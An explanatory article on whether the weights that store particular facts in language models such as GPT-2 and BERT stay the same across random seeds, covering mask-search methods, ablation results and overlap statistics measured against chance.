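# Are the same facts stored in the same parameters? Overlap and robustness of knowledge subnetworks across random seeds

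## What it means for two models to store a fact in the same place

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, until the predictions fit a large body of writing. The finished model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", although nobody programmed in that sentence or a table of capitals, so the information must be in the weights in some form. Researchers have looked for the weights responsible, and some have found small groups whose removal makes a model lose chosen facts but leaves nearly everything else intact. The claim that such a group is where the model stores the fact would be more convincing if a second search, or a search of a second model, led to the same group.

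### How a model expresses a fact

Work on this question treats a fact as a triplet of two things and the relation between them, such as (house, IsA, building). In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) turn the triplet into a sentence, leave out the last word and give the model "A house is a ___". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of "building" shows how confidently it expresses the fact. Researchers usually summarize that confidence as perplexity. For one missing word, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the correct word, so higher perplexity means less confidence. A probability of 2%, for example, gives a perplexity of 50.

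Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. On eleven facts linked to the word "building", Bayazit and colleagues measured an average perplexity of about 52 before removing anything from the model, which means the right word typically got a probability of about one in fifty. That is far higher than the probability of an arbitrary word, but it is weak knowledge of the fact by everyday standards.

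Wording also changes the score. The same researchers try several templates for each fact, including "is a" and "is a kind of", and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) cites a stricter standard, under which a model counts as knowing a fact only if it predicts the correct answer. By either standard, a model stores a fact if its weights produce the right completion, whether or not it understands what a house is.

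### Weights, neurons and what it means to remove them

Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). For each word of the prompt, the network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. One part of each layer, attention, moves information from one word's list to another's. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. In "A house is a", attention has to bring information about "house" to the last position, because the model predicts the next word from there.

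The other part of a layer, the feed-forward part, transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write its output as W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are further learned numbers, and σ is a simple function applied to each intermediate number separately. These intermediate numbers are the neurons. Each neuron receives its input through one row of W₁ and passes its value on through one column of W₂.

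BERT-base, the older fill-in-the-blank model that Dai and colleagues study, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Selecting one neuron therefore selects more than 1,500 weights. This may be too coarse for a single fact, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so Bayazit and colleagues search among individual weights as well as neurons.

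Removing a weight, or ablating it, means setting it to zero so that its connection contributes nothing, while all other weights keep their values. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each weight in the chosen subnetwork. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region suggests what the region does.

Dai and colleagues identified about four neurons per fact in BERT and set their values to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing all of their outgoing weights. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% when they zeroed neurons chosen simply for being active. The identified neurons clearly matter, but about 70% of the original probability remained, so the model must also use other parts.

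Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for a neuron's output. The neuron's usual output may be far from zero, so the change can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the fact. Some researchers therefore substitute the neuron's average output, or its output on a different input.

### Three meanings of "random seed"

Training a model involves chance, and so does searching it for the parameters that store a fact. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator and determines which numbers it produces. Researchers can change the seed at three stages, and the question of whether a fact stays in the same place means something different at each.

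A *search seed* is the random seed for the procedure that looks for a subnetwork in one trained model. The procedure learns its mask through training that involves random draws, so Bayazit and colleagues ran it with three seeds for each group of facts. They kept GPT-2 small unchanged between runs.

A *fine-tuning seed* is the random seed used in further training of an already trained model. Runs with different fine-tuning seeds start with identical weights and then diverge. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares which weights each run changed and reports an overlap well above chance. These are not necessarily the weights whose removal suppresses a fact, because fine-tuning may leave the weights that an old fact depends on unchanged.

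A *pretraining seed* controls the randomness in training a model from scratch. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models for *PolyPythias*, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Together with existing models, these gave ten versions of each size. The seed set the initial weights and how the training text was split into batches, and everything else stayed the same. The ten versions had similar accuracy on standard tests, apart from two outliers at the largest size. They agreed less on individual answers, with agreement settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

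Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that predictions of rare words and content words converge more slowly and less reliably across seeds than predictions of frequent words and function words. Many statements of fact end in a rare word or a content word, so two models from different pretraining seeds may differ in whether they have a given fact. A comparison of where they store it therefore has to begin by checking that both models have it.

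An answer at one stage does not settle the others. If three searches in one model find three different subnetworks, the search may be noisy, or the model may contain several groups of weights whose removal has the same effect. Neither explanation shows how a retrained model would store the fact. Agreement between two fine-tuning runs is also limited evidence, because it may only reflect their shared starting point.

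Models trained from scratch are hard to compare weight by weight, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what the network computes (permutation symmetry). Weight number 4,000 in one model therefore has no special relation to weight number 4,000 in another. Two models could work in exactly the same way and still show no more overlap than expected by chance.

The search seed also affects every comparison between models. If two searches of the same model find subnetworks that share few weights, searches of two different models probably will too, and the small overlap is no evidence that the models differ.

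### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A subnetwork is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone. It is specific if removing it harms its own facts or task more than others. Researchers test necessity by removing the subnetwork, and sufficiency by keeping it and disabling the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a version of the sufficiency test in which everything outside the subnetwork receives values from a corrupted input. Testing specificity requires control facts. Bayazit and colleagues build necessity and specificity into their search by looking for a subnetwork whose removal suppresses the target facts but leaves the model's output on other facts and ordinary text nearly unchanged.

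Parameters can be necessary for recalling a fact, and specific to that fact, without storing it. In a library that depends on electric light, cutting the power cable stops readers from looking anything up, so the cable is necessary, although it contains no books. A specificity check would rule out the cable as the place where any one subject is stored, because cutting it affects every subject. But if a separate wire powers the lamp over the geography shelves, cutting that wire affects only geography, so the wire would pass both tests even though it contains no information about geography.

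Something similar happens in real models. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroed five attention heads in a model with about seven billion weights. The probability of correct answers to sums with clock times fell to about 15% of its original value, compared with about 60% for the worst-affected control task. Restoring the leading head's output on the prompt alone repaired 82% of the damage, which could mean that this head carries the instruction to add.

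Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The score of the addition answer rose, but it rose even more in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head had carried general context. These tasks involve arithmetic rather than stored facts, but the failed inference, from the effect of removing a component to its role, is the same for both.

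A negative result can also mislead. If the library owns two copies of an atlas, losing one makes no difference to readers, even if they had been using that copy. Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that redundant pathways can make a part that the model uses look dispensable.

Sufficiency also doesn't single out one location. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other pathways may be equally sufficient. Bayazit and colleagues searched for weights that could express the target facts on their own and found a very small subnetwork, but removing it damaged other facts too. They think such weights may compute a function that yields the fact without being responsible for it in the full model. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, meaning a set of connected components said to carry out a task,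 is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

The meaning of a low overlap depends on whether the subnetworks are necessary or sufficient for the fact. Two subnetworks with no weights in common may each be necessary even if the fact has only one route through the network, because removing either one breaks that route at a different point. If each is sufficient, there are at least two routes.

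### Overlap between two sets of weights

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, or intersection over union, which is the number of items the sets share divided by the number that appear in any of them. It runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. For example, suppose a toy model has ten weights and three searches each select four of them. Each row is the mask from one search.

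| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Search B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Search C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Searches A and B share weights 4 and 9 and together select six different weights, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 33%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* uses a one-sided overlap, which would be 50% here because half of A's weights also belong to B.

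Overlap also depends on how many sets are compared. Each pair of searches here has an overlap of 33%, but only weight 4 appears in all three, out of seven weights that appear in any, so the three-way overlap is 1/7, or 14%. Bayazit and colleagues report three-way figures, which will look low beside pairwise ones. Any overlap figure needs a comparison with chance. Two random picks of four weights out of ten share 1.6 on average, so the two weights that A and B share are only slightly more than chance would produce.

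### Why the location matters

Some researchers want to correct a model without retraining it. Dai and colleagues altered the weights of the neurons they found to update some facts and erase others, with moderate side effects on other knowledge. Later editing methods also begin by locating the layer to change. Such a correction is easier to trust if the located weights are the ones the model relies on, and harder to trust if another search would have found different weights.

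A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge from a model cannot stop after removing one necessary subnetwork, because this may block one way of retrieving the knowledge without erasing it. Barez and colleagues warn that pruning and similar methods often suppress a concept without eliminating it, and that the model may later relearn it.

Barez and colleagues list stability across random seeds among five dimensions for judging any claim about a model's internals, and they caution that an explanation that holds at one point in training may fail at another. If facts are stored in the same locations from one training run to the next, an auditor could reuse a map of one model on its successor; otherwise, the auditor would have to search each new model separately.

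## How a subnetwork that carries chosen facts is found

Bayazit and colleagues look for a group of weights whose removal makes the model lose the chosen facts and nothing else. They cannot test every group, because even 300 weights have more subsets than the observable universe has atoms, and GPT-2 small has 117 million weights. Instead, they give each weight a score for membership in the subnetwork and adjust the scores by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method used to train the model. The model's own weights stay fixed.

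The masking technique comes from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which used it to look for groups of weights that each handle one task. There, the mask keeps the weights a task needs and switches off the rest, and inverting the mask then shows whether the task fails without those weights. Bayazit and colleagues instead train on the inverted mask directly, so they select a subnetwork by how the model behaves after it is removed.

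### The facts and the layers

The target facts come from two public databases. WordNet links English words to broader terms, as in (message, IsA, communication), and ConceptNet holds everyday knowledge with many kinds of relation, such as "A fruit can be eaten". For each target set, Bayazit and colleagues picked a starting entry at random and collected facts up to three links away from it. They built seven WordNet sets of 11 to 19 facts and three ConceptNet sets of 36 to 40. Every fact ends in a word that GPT-2 treats as a single unit, or token, so the model's confidence in the fact is a single probability.

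The control facts are thousands of other triplets from the same database. The researchers dropped every control fact that shares an entry with any target set, so the control tests only unrelated facts. It would not show whether removing the "communication" subnetwork also damaged other things the model knows about messages. For general language, they used WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia.

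The search covered only the upper half of the layers (layers 7 to 12 in GPT-2 small) because earlier studies had linked the lowest layers to basic features of language that any fact may depend on. A trial on four fact sets supported this choice. Removing the subnetwork raised the perplexity of the control facts by an average of 11.8 when the search covered all twelve layers, compared with 0.4 when it covered only the upper six.

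When the researchers confined the search to the last three layers, it still found a subnetwork whose removal suppressed the target facts at least as strongly. The location of a subnetwork therefore depends partly on which layers the researchers search. Finding one in layers 7 to 12 is not evidence that layers 1 to 6 are uninvolved in the same facts.

### From scores to a mask

Call the score of weight number *i* lᵢ. It can be any number, and a higher score makes the weight more likely to enter the subnetwork. The mask itself has to consist of zeros and ones, which is awkward for gradient descent. A tiny change in a score usually leaves a zero a zero, so there is no slope to follow. The search therefore begins by turning each score into a number between 0 and 1:

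sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each weight. The term that contains them is called Gumbel noise. The constant τ sets how sharply sᵢ moves from 0 to 1.

The second step applies a threshold of 0.5:

mᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]_detach + sᵢ

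The expression 1(sᵢ > 0.5) equals one if sᵢ is above 0.5 and zero otherwise. "Detach" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates slopes. The two copies of sᵢ cancel in the value of mᵢ, which leaves exactly zero or one. The slope comes only from the sᵢ outside the bracket, which changes smoothly. This method, called a straight-through estimator, gives gradient descent an approximate slope while the network runs with a true zero-or-one mask.

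For example, every score starts at about −0.2. If U₁ is 0.7 and U₂ is 0.4, the noise adds 0.94, the total is positive, and the weight enters the mask. If the two values are swapped, the noise subtracts 0.94 and the weight stays out. A weight with score lᵢ enters the mask with probability σ(lᵢ), which is 45% at the start. Training pushes this probability close to zero for most weights.

As *Are Neural Nets Modular?* notes, a binary mask can only keep or remove a weight. Training fractional masks would be simpler because it would skip the threshold, but fractions would rescale the weights, and the search could build a new network by adjusting millions of them.

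The search seed determines the noise and the order in which the control facts and the Wikipedia text appear. The target facts add no variation, since the search uses all of them at each of its 40,000 steps. All scores start at the same value, so two searches with different seeds diverge only because of the noise and the ordering.

### Four losses

The search by Bayazit and colleagues combines four losses, which are numbers that training is designed to lower. In the formulas, θ is the model's weights and m is the mask, so (1 − m)θ is the model that remains after removal. The function f gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens after a prompt x. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities q are from the probabilities p and is zero if they are identical.

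- Suppression, with x a target fact: L₁ = D(uniform ‖ f(x, (1 − m)θ))
- Control facts, with x a control fact: L₂ = D(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x, (1 − m)θ))
- General language, with x a passage of Wikipedia text: L₃ = D(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x, (1 − m)θ))
- Sparsity: L₄ = the average of σ(lᵢ) over all weights in the search

The first loss pushes the remaining model towards giving every token the same probability after "A message is a type of". Any damage that flattens the model's predictions lowers this loss, because it doesn't target the right answer specifically. The second and third losses penalize such damage elsewhere by comparing the remaining model with the original on control facts and ordinary text. The fourth equals the expected share of weights in the mask, because σ(lᵢ) is the probability that weight *i* is included.

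The total loss is 1.5L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + λL₄, where λ rises from 2 to 3 during the second half of training. The amount of suppression depends on these multipliers, which the researchers chose, as well as on the model. In a small trial with two fact sets and one seed, tripling the weight on suppression relative to the other losses raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of about 12,500. Tripling the weight on control facts instead raised it by 81.

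They also choose which mask saved during the search to report, partly by how small its side effects are. They first look for one that raises target perplexity by at least 35, control perplexity by at most 5 and text perplexity by at most 1. If no mask qualifies, they relax the limits on control and text perplexity in stages, and if that fails too, they take the last mask.

### What removal did to the facts

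A subnetwork's density is the percentage of the searched weights it contains, and its sparsity is the percentage it leaves out. In GPT-2 small, the weight masks for the WordNet facts had an average sparsity of 98.6%, so removing a subnetwork took out an average of 1.4% of the searched weights. This raised the perplexity of the target facts by 590.9, from an average of 162.4. As a control, Bayazit and colleagues removed as many random weights from each part of each layer as the subnetwork had there, which raised the perplexity by only 24.3.

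Removing the trained masks lowered perplexity on control facts by only 0.2, from 73.2, while removing random masks raised it by 14.6. On Wikipedia text, where perplexity started at 37.7, the increases were 0.5 for the trained masks and 2.2 for random ones. The ConceptNet results were similar. The trained masks had a sparsity of 99.1%, and removing them raised perplexity on the target facts by 636.4, compared with 21.0 for random masks. Random damage of this size therefore does not explain the increase on target facts.

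The averages hide large differences between fact sets and between seeds.

| Fact set | Facts | Perplexity before removal | Average increase | Range over three seeds | Average increase, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 11 | 51.9 | 62.3 | 13.2 to 114.1 | 5.8 |
| communication | 16 | 96.3 | 104.8 | 61.1 to 165.9 | 5.0 |
| change | 13 | 109.7 | 567.2 | 38.7 to 1,405.6 | 33.9 |
| statement | 16 | 170.2 | 152.5 | 53.5 to 248.7 | 15.6 |
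| location | 19 | 198.0 | 810.5 | 469.2 to 1,200.7 | 18.8 |
| representation | 12 | 210.7 | 221.8 | 115.5 to 334.4 | 48.8 |
| magnitude | 12 | 299.9 | 2,216.9 | 1,730.7 to 2,665.1 | 41.9 |
| fruit | 36 | 381.6 | 743.9 | 300.8 to 1,462.1 | 13.7 |
| sun | 36 | 387.5 | 888.4 | 521.0 to 1,240.1 | 29.4 |
| swimming | 40 | 517.8 | 276.8 | 240.9 to 335.4 | 19.8 |

The "magnitude" set accounts for more than half of the total increase in WordNet perplexity. For four of the seven WordNet sets, perplexity only about doubled. The model also remained far from the uniform output that the first loss is meant to produce. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform output would give a perplexity of about 50,000, whereas the WordNet average after removal was about 750. The probability of the right word typically fell from one in 160 to one in 750. "Suppressed" here means that the fact became much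 less likely, though it was usually not erased completely.

The rise in perplexity varies most between seeds for "change", a set of 13 facts. One search found a mask that raised perplexity by 1,405.6, while the weakest search found one that raised it by 38.7, although the model, facts and settings were the same. Random masks of the same size raised perplexity on this set by 25.7 to 43.3, so the weakest search did no better than chance. A single search can therefore fail even if the idea behind it is sound, and anyone comparing masks from different seeds has to check that each one works.

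### Masks over whole neurons

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search, giving one shared score to all the weights in a table that connect to the same input neuron. The resulting masks were larger, at about 5% of the searched weights, and suppressed the target facts more strongly, by 715.9 on WordNet and 22,422 on ConceptNet.

They also raised the perplexity of control facts on WordNet by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for the same number of random neurons, even though one of the losses is meant to prevent this. On ConceptNet the increase was about the same as for random neurons (71.9 and 70.4). By the definition used here, such a subnetwork is necessary for the target facts but not specific to them.

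The researchers suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. If a neuron helps to express both a target fact and a control fact, selecting whole neurons cannot separate the two facts, but selecting individual weights might. Consistent with this, none of the weight masks removed a whole neuron by selecting a full row or column of a weight matrix. This does not prove that superposition is the explanation, because a search over individual weights also has far more combinations to choose from and could succeed for that reason.

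### Searches with a loss missing or added

Bayazit and colleagues left out one loss at a time to see what each contributes, using three fact sets and two seeds. Without the suppression loss, the perplexity of the target facts fell slightly. Without the general-language loss, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 25.9 instead of 0.5.

Leaving out the control facts had the largest effect. The target facts' perplexity rose by about 21,000, but the control facts' perplexity also rose, by about 1,700, and the mask shrank to 0.2% of the searched weights. Breaking the model's ability to complete this kind of sentence thus takes fewer weights than suppressing a dozen chosen facts while leaving the others alone. Most of the weights in the normal masks seem to be needed to make the suppression specific to the chosen facts.

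The search for weights that express the target facts on their own replaces the four losses with one:

L₅ = −Σ log f(x, mθ)

The sum runs over the target facts, and f is the probability of the correct last word. This loss uses mθ, the selected weights alone, and falls as that probability rises. The resulting masks contained about 0.2% of the searched weights. Removing these weights from the full model raised target perplexity by 154.0, but also control perplexity by 83.5 on average and 234.9 in the worst case.

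When the researchers added L₅ to the original four losses, the control facts stayed nearly unchanged (−0.5) and target perplexity rose by 909.2. But the subnetwork grew to 4.3% of the searched weights, about three times the size of the normal masks on the same sets, because its weights had to express the facts as well as be necessary and specific.

### Other wordings and larger models

A mask might suppress only a particular wording of a fact rather than the fact itself. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on three fact sets with 20 wordings that the search had not used. Perplexity on the target facts rose by 492 for "communication", 685 for "location" and 916 for "representation", while perplexity on the control facts stayed the same or improved. The researchers conclude that the suppression carries over to paraphrases.

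Proportionally, though, the effect carries over only weakly. GPT-2 small already did badly on these wordings, with an average perplexity of 3,231 on the target facts before removal, so the increases are about a fifth. On the wording used in the search, the average perplexity of the same three sets more than tripled.

Tests on three larger versions of GPT-2 used the same three sets, with two seeds per set. Target perplexity rose by an average of 256 in GPT-2 medium (345 million weights), 5,780 in GPT-2 large (774 million) and 536 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Random masks raised it by 32.1, 6.8 and 1.6 respectively. Perplexity on control facts changed little in all three models, so the method is not limited to GPT-2 small, but it did not become more reliable with size. In GPT-2 medium, one of the two "communication" searches made the target facts slightly more likely, and in GPT-2 large the two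 "representation" searches produced increases of about 3,000 and 23,700.

### How many weights this involves

A subnetwork with a sparsity of nearly 99% still contains many weights. Each layer of GPT-2 small has four attention tables of 768 × 768 weights and two feed-forward tables of 768 × 3,072, about 7.1 million weights in all, so six layers have about 42 million. For the "communication", "location" and "representation" sets, the masks contained 1.2% of these on average, or about half a million weights for 12 to 19 facts.

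Divided evenly, the half million weights come to about 30,000 per fact, but the search does not assign particular weights to particular facts. Some of the weights may also be unnecessary, because the sparsity loss competes with the other three losses and the search stops after a fixed number of steps.

### Knowledge neurons

An earlier method arrived at far smaller groups. Dai and colleagues do not train anything. They give each feed-forward neuron in BERT-base an attribution score for a given prompt:

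Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal value, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's value, and P′ is its slope. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron moves from zero to its normal value, and the formula adds up the resulting changes in probability. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.2 with the neuron at zero and 0.5 at its normal value, the score is 0.3. The researchers approximate the integral in 20 steps.

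One prompt yields many high-scoring neurons, including some that respond to wording or grammar. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues use several prompts for each fact, such as different ways of saying that X is a member of Y. For each prompt, they select the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score, then keep only those selected for most of the prompts. This leaves an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of the model's 36,864, and most of those selected are in the top layers.

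The number four partly results from the procedure. The researchers first require a neuron to appear in 70% of the prompts, then raise or lower this threshold for each relation until the average number of neurons is between two and five. A looser rule would have given larger groups. The small size of the groups also helps explain why so much of the original probability remains when the researchers set the neurons to zero.

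The neurons respond to the facts to some degree. Doubling their values raised the probability of the correct answer by 31% on average. Their average activation was 0.485 on web sentences that mentioned both entities in the triplet and close to zero on sentences that mentioned only the first. However, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Some of the neurons therefore probably belong to a relation, such as being the capital of a country, rather than to one fact.

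Dai and colleagues also erased whole relations by zeroing the outgoing weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each relation. Perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation and by 1% to 10% on other relations. The rise on the erased relation is of the same order as the doubling that Bayazit and colleagues saw for several of their WordNet sets, but the models and the facts differ too much for a direct comparison.

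Attribution scores one neuron at a time, so it can miss pairs of neurons that compensate for each other. A mask search can find such pairs because it removes many weights together. Attribution is fast, at about 13 seconds per fact, and it involves no random draws, so repeating it on the same model with the same prompts gives the same neurons. A different method might still find different ones. Later work has questioned whether the neurons that attribution finds hold facts at all.

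### Mask search in larger models

Both sets of results come from an earlier generation of models. BERT-base and GPT-2 small have little more than 100 million weights each. Bayazit and colleagues presented their paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, but they had not tried the method on models with seven billion weights or more.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) adapted it to four such models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The masks select attention heads and feed-forward neurons instead of single weights. Each search targets one fact in one question format, for example the capital of France as an open question. The remaining model has to fail on that question but still answer it in other formats, such as multiple choice, and answer the same kind of question about other countries. The model already recalls the targeted facts reliably,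 whereas GPT-2 did not reliably recall many of the facts used in its experiments.

They also test whether the selected components are sufficient to produce the answer. They replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, which removes the information that identifies the fact, and then restore the selected components to their values from the original prompt. If the components carry enough information, the model should answer "Paris" again.

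In a seven-billion-weight model asked about official languages, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the target question by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components' values on the corrupted prompt recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. All figures come from wordings that were not used in the search.

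In GPT-2, by contrast, the neuron masks damaged control facts. Elhelo and colleagues target one fact at a time, include attention heads and use larger models, and any of these differences could explain the better separation. Their finding also limits what can be concluded from a mask, since a subnetwork may be critical for a fact only as the answer to one type of question. Finding all the masks for one fact takes about five hours on a graphics processor. Their main experiment trains one mask for each fact and format, so it does not show how much the results would vary with the search seed.

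Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, use less computation to select individual weights in models of 8 to 14 billion weights, but they look for personas instead of facts. They multiply the size of each weight by the average activity of its input on sample texts and keep the highest-scoring weights, which takes minutes and no training. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) learns its masks from data, but the masks determine which weights may change while the model unlearns something, so the weights don't stay fixed during the search.

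A mask also assumes that each weight is either in a subnetwork or outside it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, so a single weight can contribute to several components. Training favours components that the model needs on only a few inputs, and tests them by removing the unneeded ones in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. This test is stricter than a mask search, which only requires the mask to work when the whole subnetwork is removed together. So far they have applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which is smaller than GPT-2 small.

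## How much the subnetworks overlap when the search is repeated on one model

Bayazit and colleagues compared the masks from their three search seeds weight by weight for the "communication", "location" and "representation" facts. Of the weights that at least one search selected, only about 3.7% appeared in all three masks. The share was similar for each set of facts, at 3.8% for "communication", 3.76% for "location" and 3.5% for "representation".

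The overlap was also low in nearly every part of every layer. It was highest, at about 10%, in the last layer's attention output matrix, through which attention adds its results to the residual stream. Masks over whole neurons had a much higher three-way overlap, 34% to 44%.

The low overlap between weight masks is not due to failed searches. In each of the three sets, even the weakest mask raised the perplexity of the target facts more than any random mask of the same size. The weakest "communication" mask raised it by 61, compared with at most 10 for the random masks. The margin was smallest for "representation", where the weakest mask raised it by 116 and the random masks by at most 80.

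The masks also differed in size, which limited how much they could overlap. The "representation" masks contained between 1.2% and 2.9% of the searched weights, so their overlap could not have exceeded about 41% even if the largest had contained the other two. For "communication" and "location" the limit was at least 70%. The measured overlaps are so far below these limits that the difference in size explains little of why they are low.

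### The overlap expected by chance

An overlap of 3.7% sounds close to nothing, but random masks this small would share far less. Suppose each mask includes each weight with probability d, independently of the other weights and masks. A weight is then in both of two masks with probability d², and in at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − d)², which equals 2d − d². Dividing the first by the second gives the chance overlap for two masks:

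J₂ = d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)

The same reasoning for three masks gives:

J₃ = d³ / (1 − (1 − d)³)

The masks had an average density of 1.2% across the three fact sets. At that density, chance overlap is about 0.6% for two masks and 0.005% for three. Three random masks of half a million weights each, drawn from the 42 million searched weights, would share about 70 weights. The trained masks shared between 40,000 and 50,000, and their three-way overlap was about 750 times the chance level.

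These formulas assume that a mask is equally likely to include any weight, but the trained masks are much denser in some parts of the network than in others. Masks that concentrate on the same parts will share more weights, even if the weights within those parts are chosen at random. For example, if half of each mask lay in the same tenth of the searched weights, chance overlap would rise to about 1.7% for two masks and 0.06% for three. The measured overlap would then be about 60 times chance, instead of 750 times.

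The random masks that Bayazit and colleagues removed as a control would be a better baseline because they match the trained masks part by part. However, Bayazit and colleagues did not report how much the random masks overlap.

### Overlap between pairs of masks

The 3.7% is the overlap among all three masks, so the average overlap between two masks must be higher. Bayazit and colleagues give no pairwise figures, so the estimates below are calculated from the rounded densities in their paper.

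A single mask contained 1.2% of the searched weights on average. About 0.5% of the weights were in at least two of the three masks and 0.1% were in all three, so 0.4% were in exactly two. A weight in exactly two masks is shared by one of the three possible pairs, and a weight in all three is shared by every pair. The average pair therefore shares (0.4 + 3 × 0.1) / 3, or about 0.23% of the searched weights, which is about a fifth of the weights in one mask. Two masks of 1.2% that share 0.23% have a union of about 2.17%, so their Jaccard overlap is about 11%.

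Because the densities are rounded to one decimal place, the true average could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%. The densities themselves are also in some doubt, since the paper prints identical figures for combinations of masks for different facts. However, the single-mask density and the 3.7% overlap also appear elsewhere in the paper, and they are enough to set a lower limit: three masks of equal size with a three-way overlap of 3.7% must have an average pairwise overlap of at least about 5%.

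For neuron masks, a single mask has a density of 4.8%, while 4.5% of neurons appear in at least two of the three masks and 2.7% appear in all three. Two masks share 3.3% of neurons on average, a pairwise overlap (intersection over union) of about 52%.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Neuron masks are about four times as dense as weight masks, and denser masks overlap more by chance. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why neuron masks agree more. A measure of agreement that allows for density is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two masks agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 if they are identical. For two masks of density d that share a fraction q of the searchable weights or neurons, it is:

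κ = (q − d²) / (d − d²)

The numerator is how far the shared fraction exceeds chance. The denominator is the largest possible excess, which occurs when the masks are identical and q equals d. For weights, κ = (0.23% − 0.014%) / (1.2% − 0.014%), or about 0.18, so the overlap is slightly less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For neurons, κ is about 0.67.

| | Weight masks | Neuron masks |
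|---|---|---|
| Density of one mask | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Three-way overlap, measured | 3.7% | 34% to 44% |
| Three-way overlap, by chance | 0.005% | 0.08% |
| Pairwise overlap, estimated | 11% | 52% |
| Pairwise overlap, by chance | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Cohen's kappa, estimated | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Density therefore accounts for little of the difference between weight masks and neuron masks. A more important reason may be that a neuron search chooses from tens of thousands of neurons instead of 42 million weights. Neurons are also less interchangeable. If two weights feed the same neuron, removing either one may have a similar effect, so the choice between them may depend on noise. A search over whole neurons does not have to choose between those weights.

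The neuron masks agree more across searches, but those for WordNet facts also damaged control facts. Repeated searches might select the same neurons because much of the model's output depends on them, whichever facts are targeted. If so, the high overlap would be weak evidence of where the target facts are stored.

### Masks for different facts

If the weights that the three searches share are specific to the target facts, masks for different facts should share fewer weights. Bayazit and colleagues tested this by keeping the seed fixed and comparing the masks for "communication", "location" and "representation". The three-way overlap averaged 3.56%, almost the same as the 3.7% for repeated searches on the same facts. The three seeds gave 4.08%, 4.01% and 2.65%, which vary much more than the two averages differ. In the last layer's attention output table, masks for different facts overlapped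 by about 12%, compared with about 10% for masks for the same facts.

An overlap 750 times the chance level shows that the searches consistently favour some weights over others. But they do so to about the same degree when the facts change, so the overlap is not evidence that those weights store the facts.

The masks may overlap because the searches share more than the target facts. They all use the same control facts and Wikipedia text, and two of the four losses depend only on these. When the researchers left out the suppression loss, so that nothing in the training referred to the target facts, the masks still contained 0.5% of the searched weights. Removing these weights made the model slightly better at the control facts. Such weights could enter a mask for any set of facts, and there are more than enough of them to account for the 0.1% that all three masks share. Bayazit and colleagues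 do not report whether the shared weights are among them.

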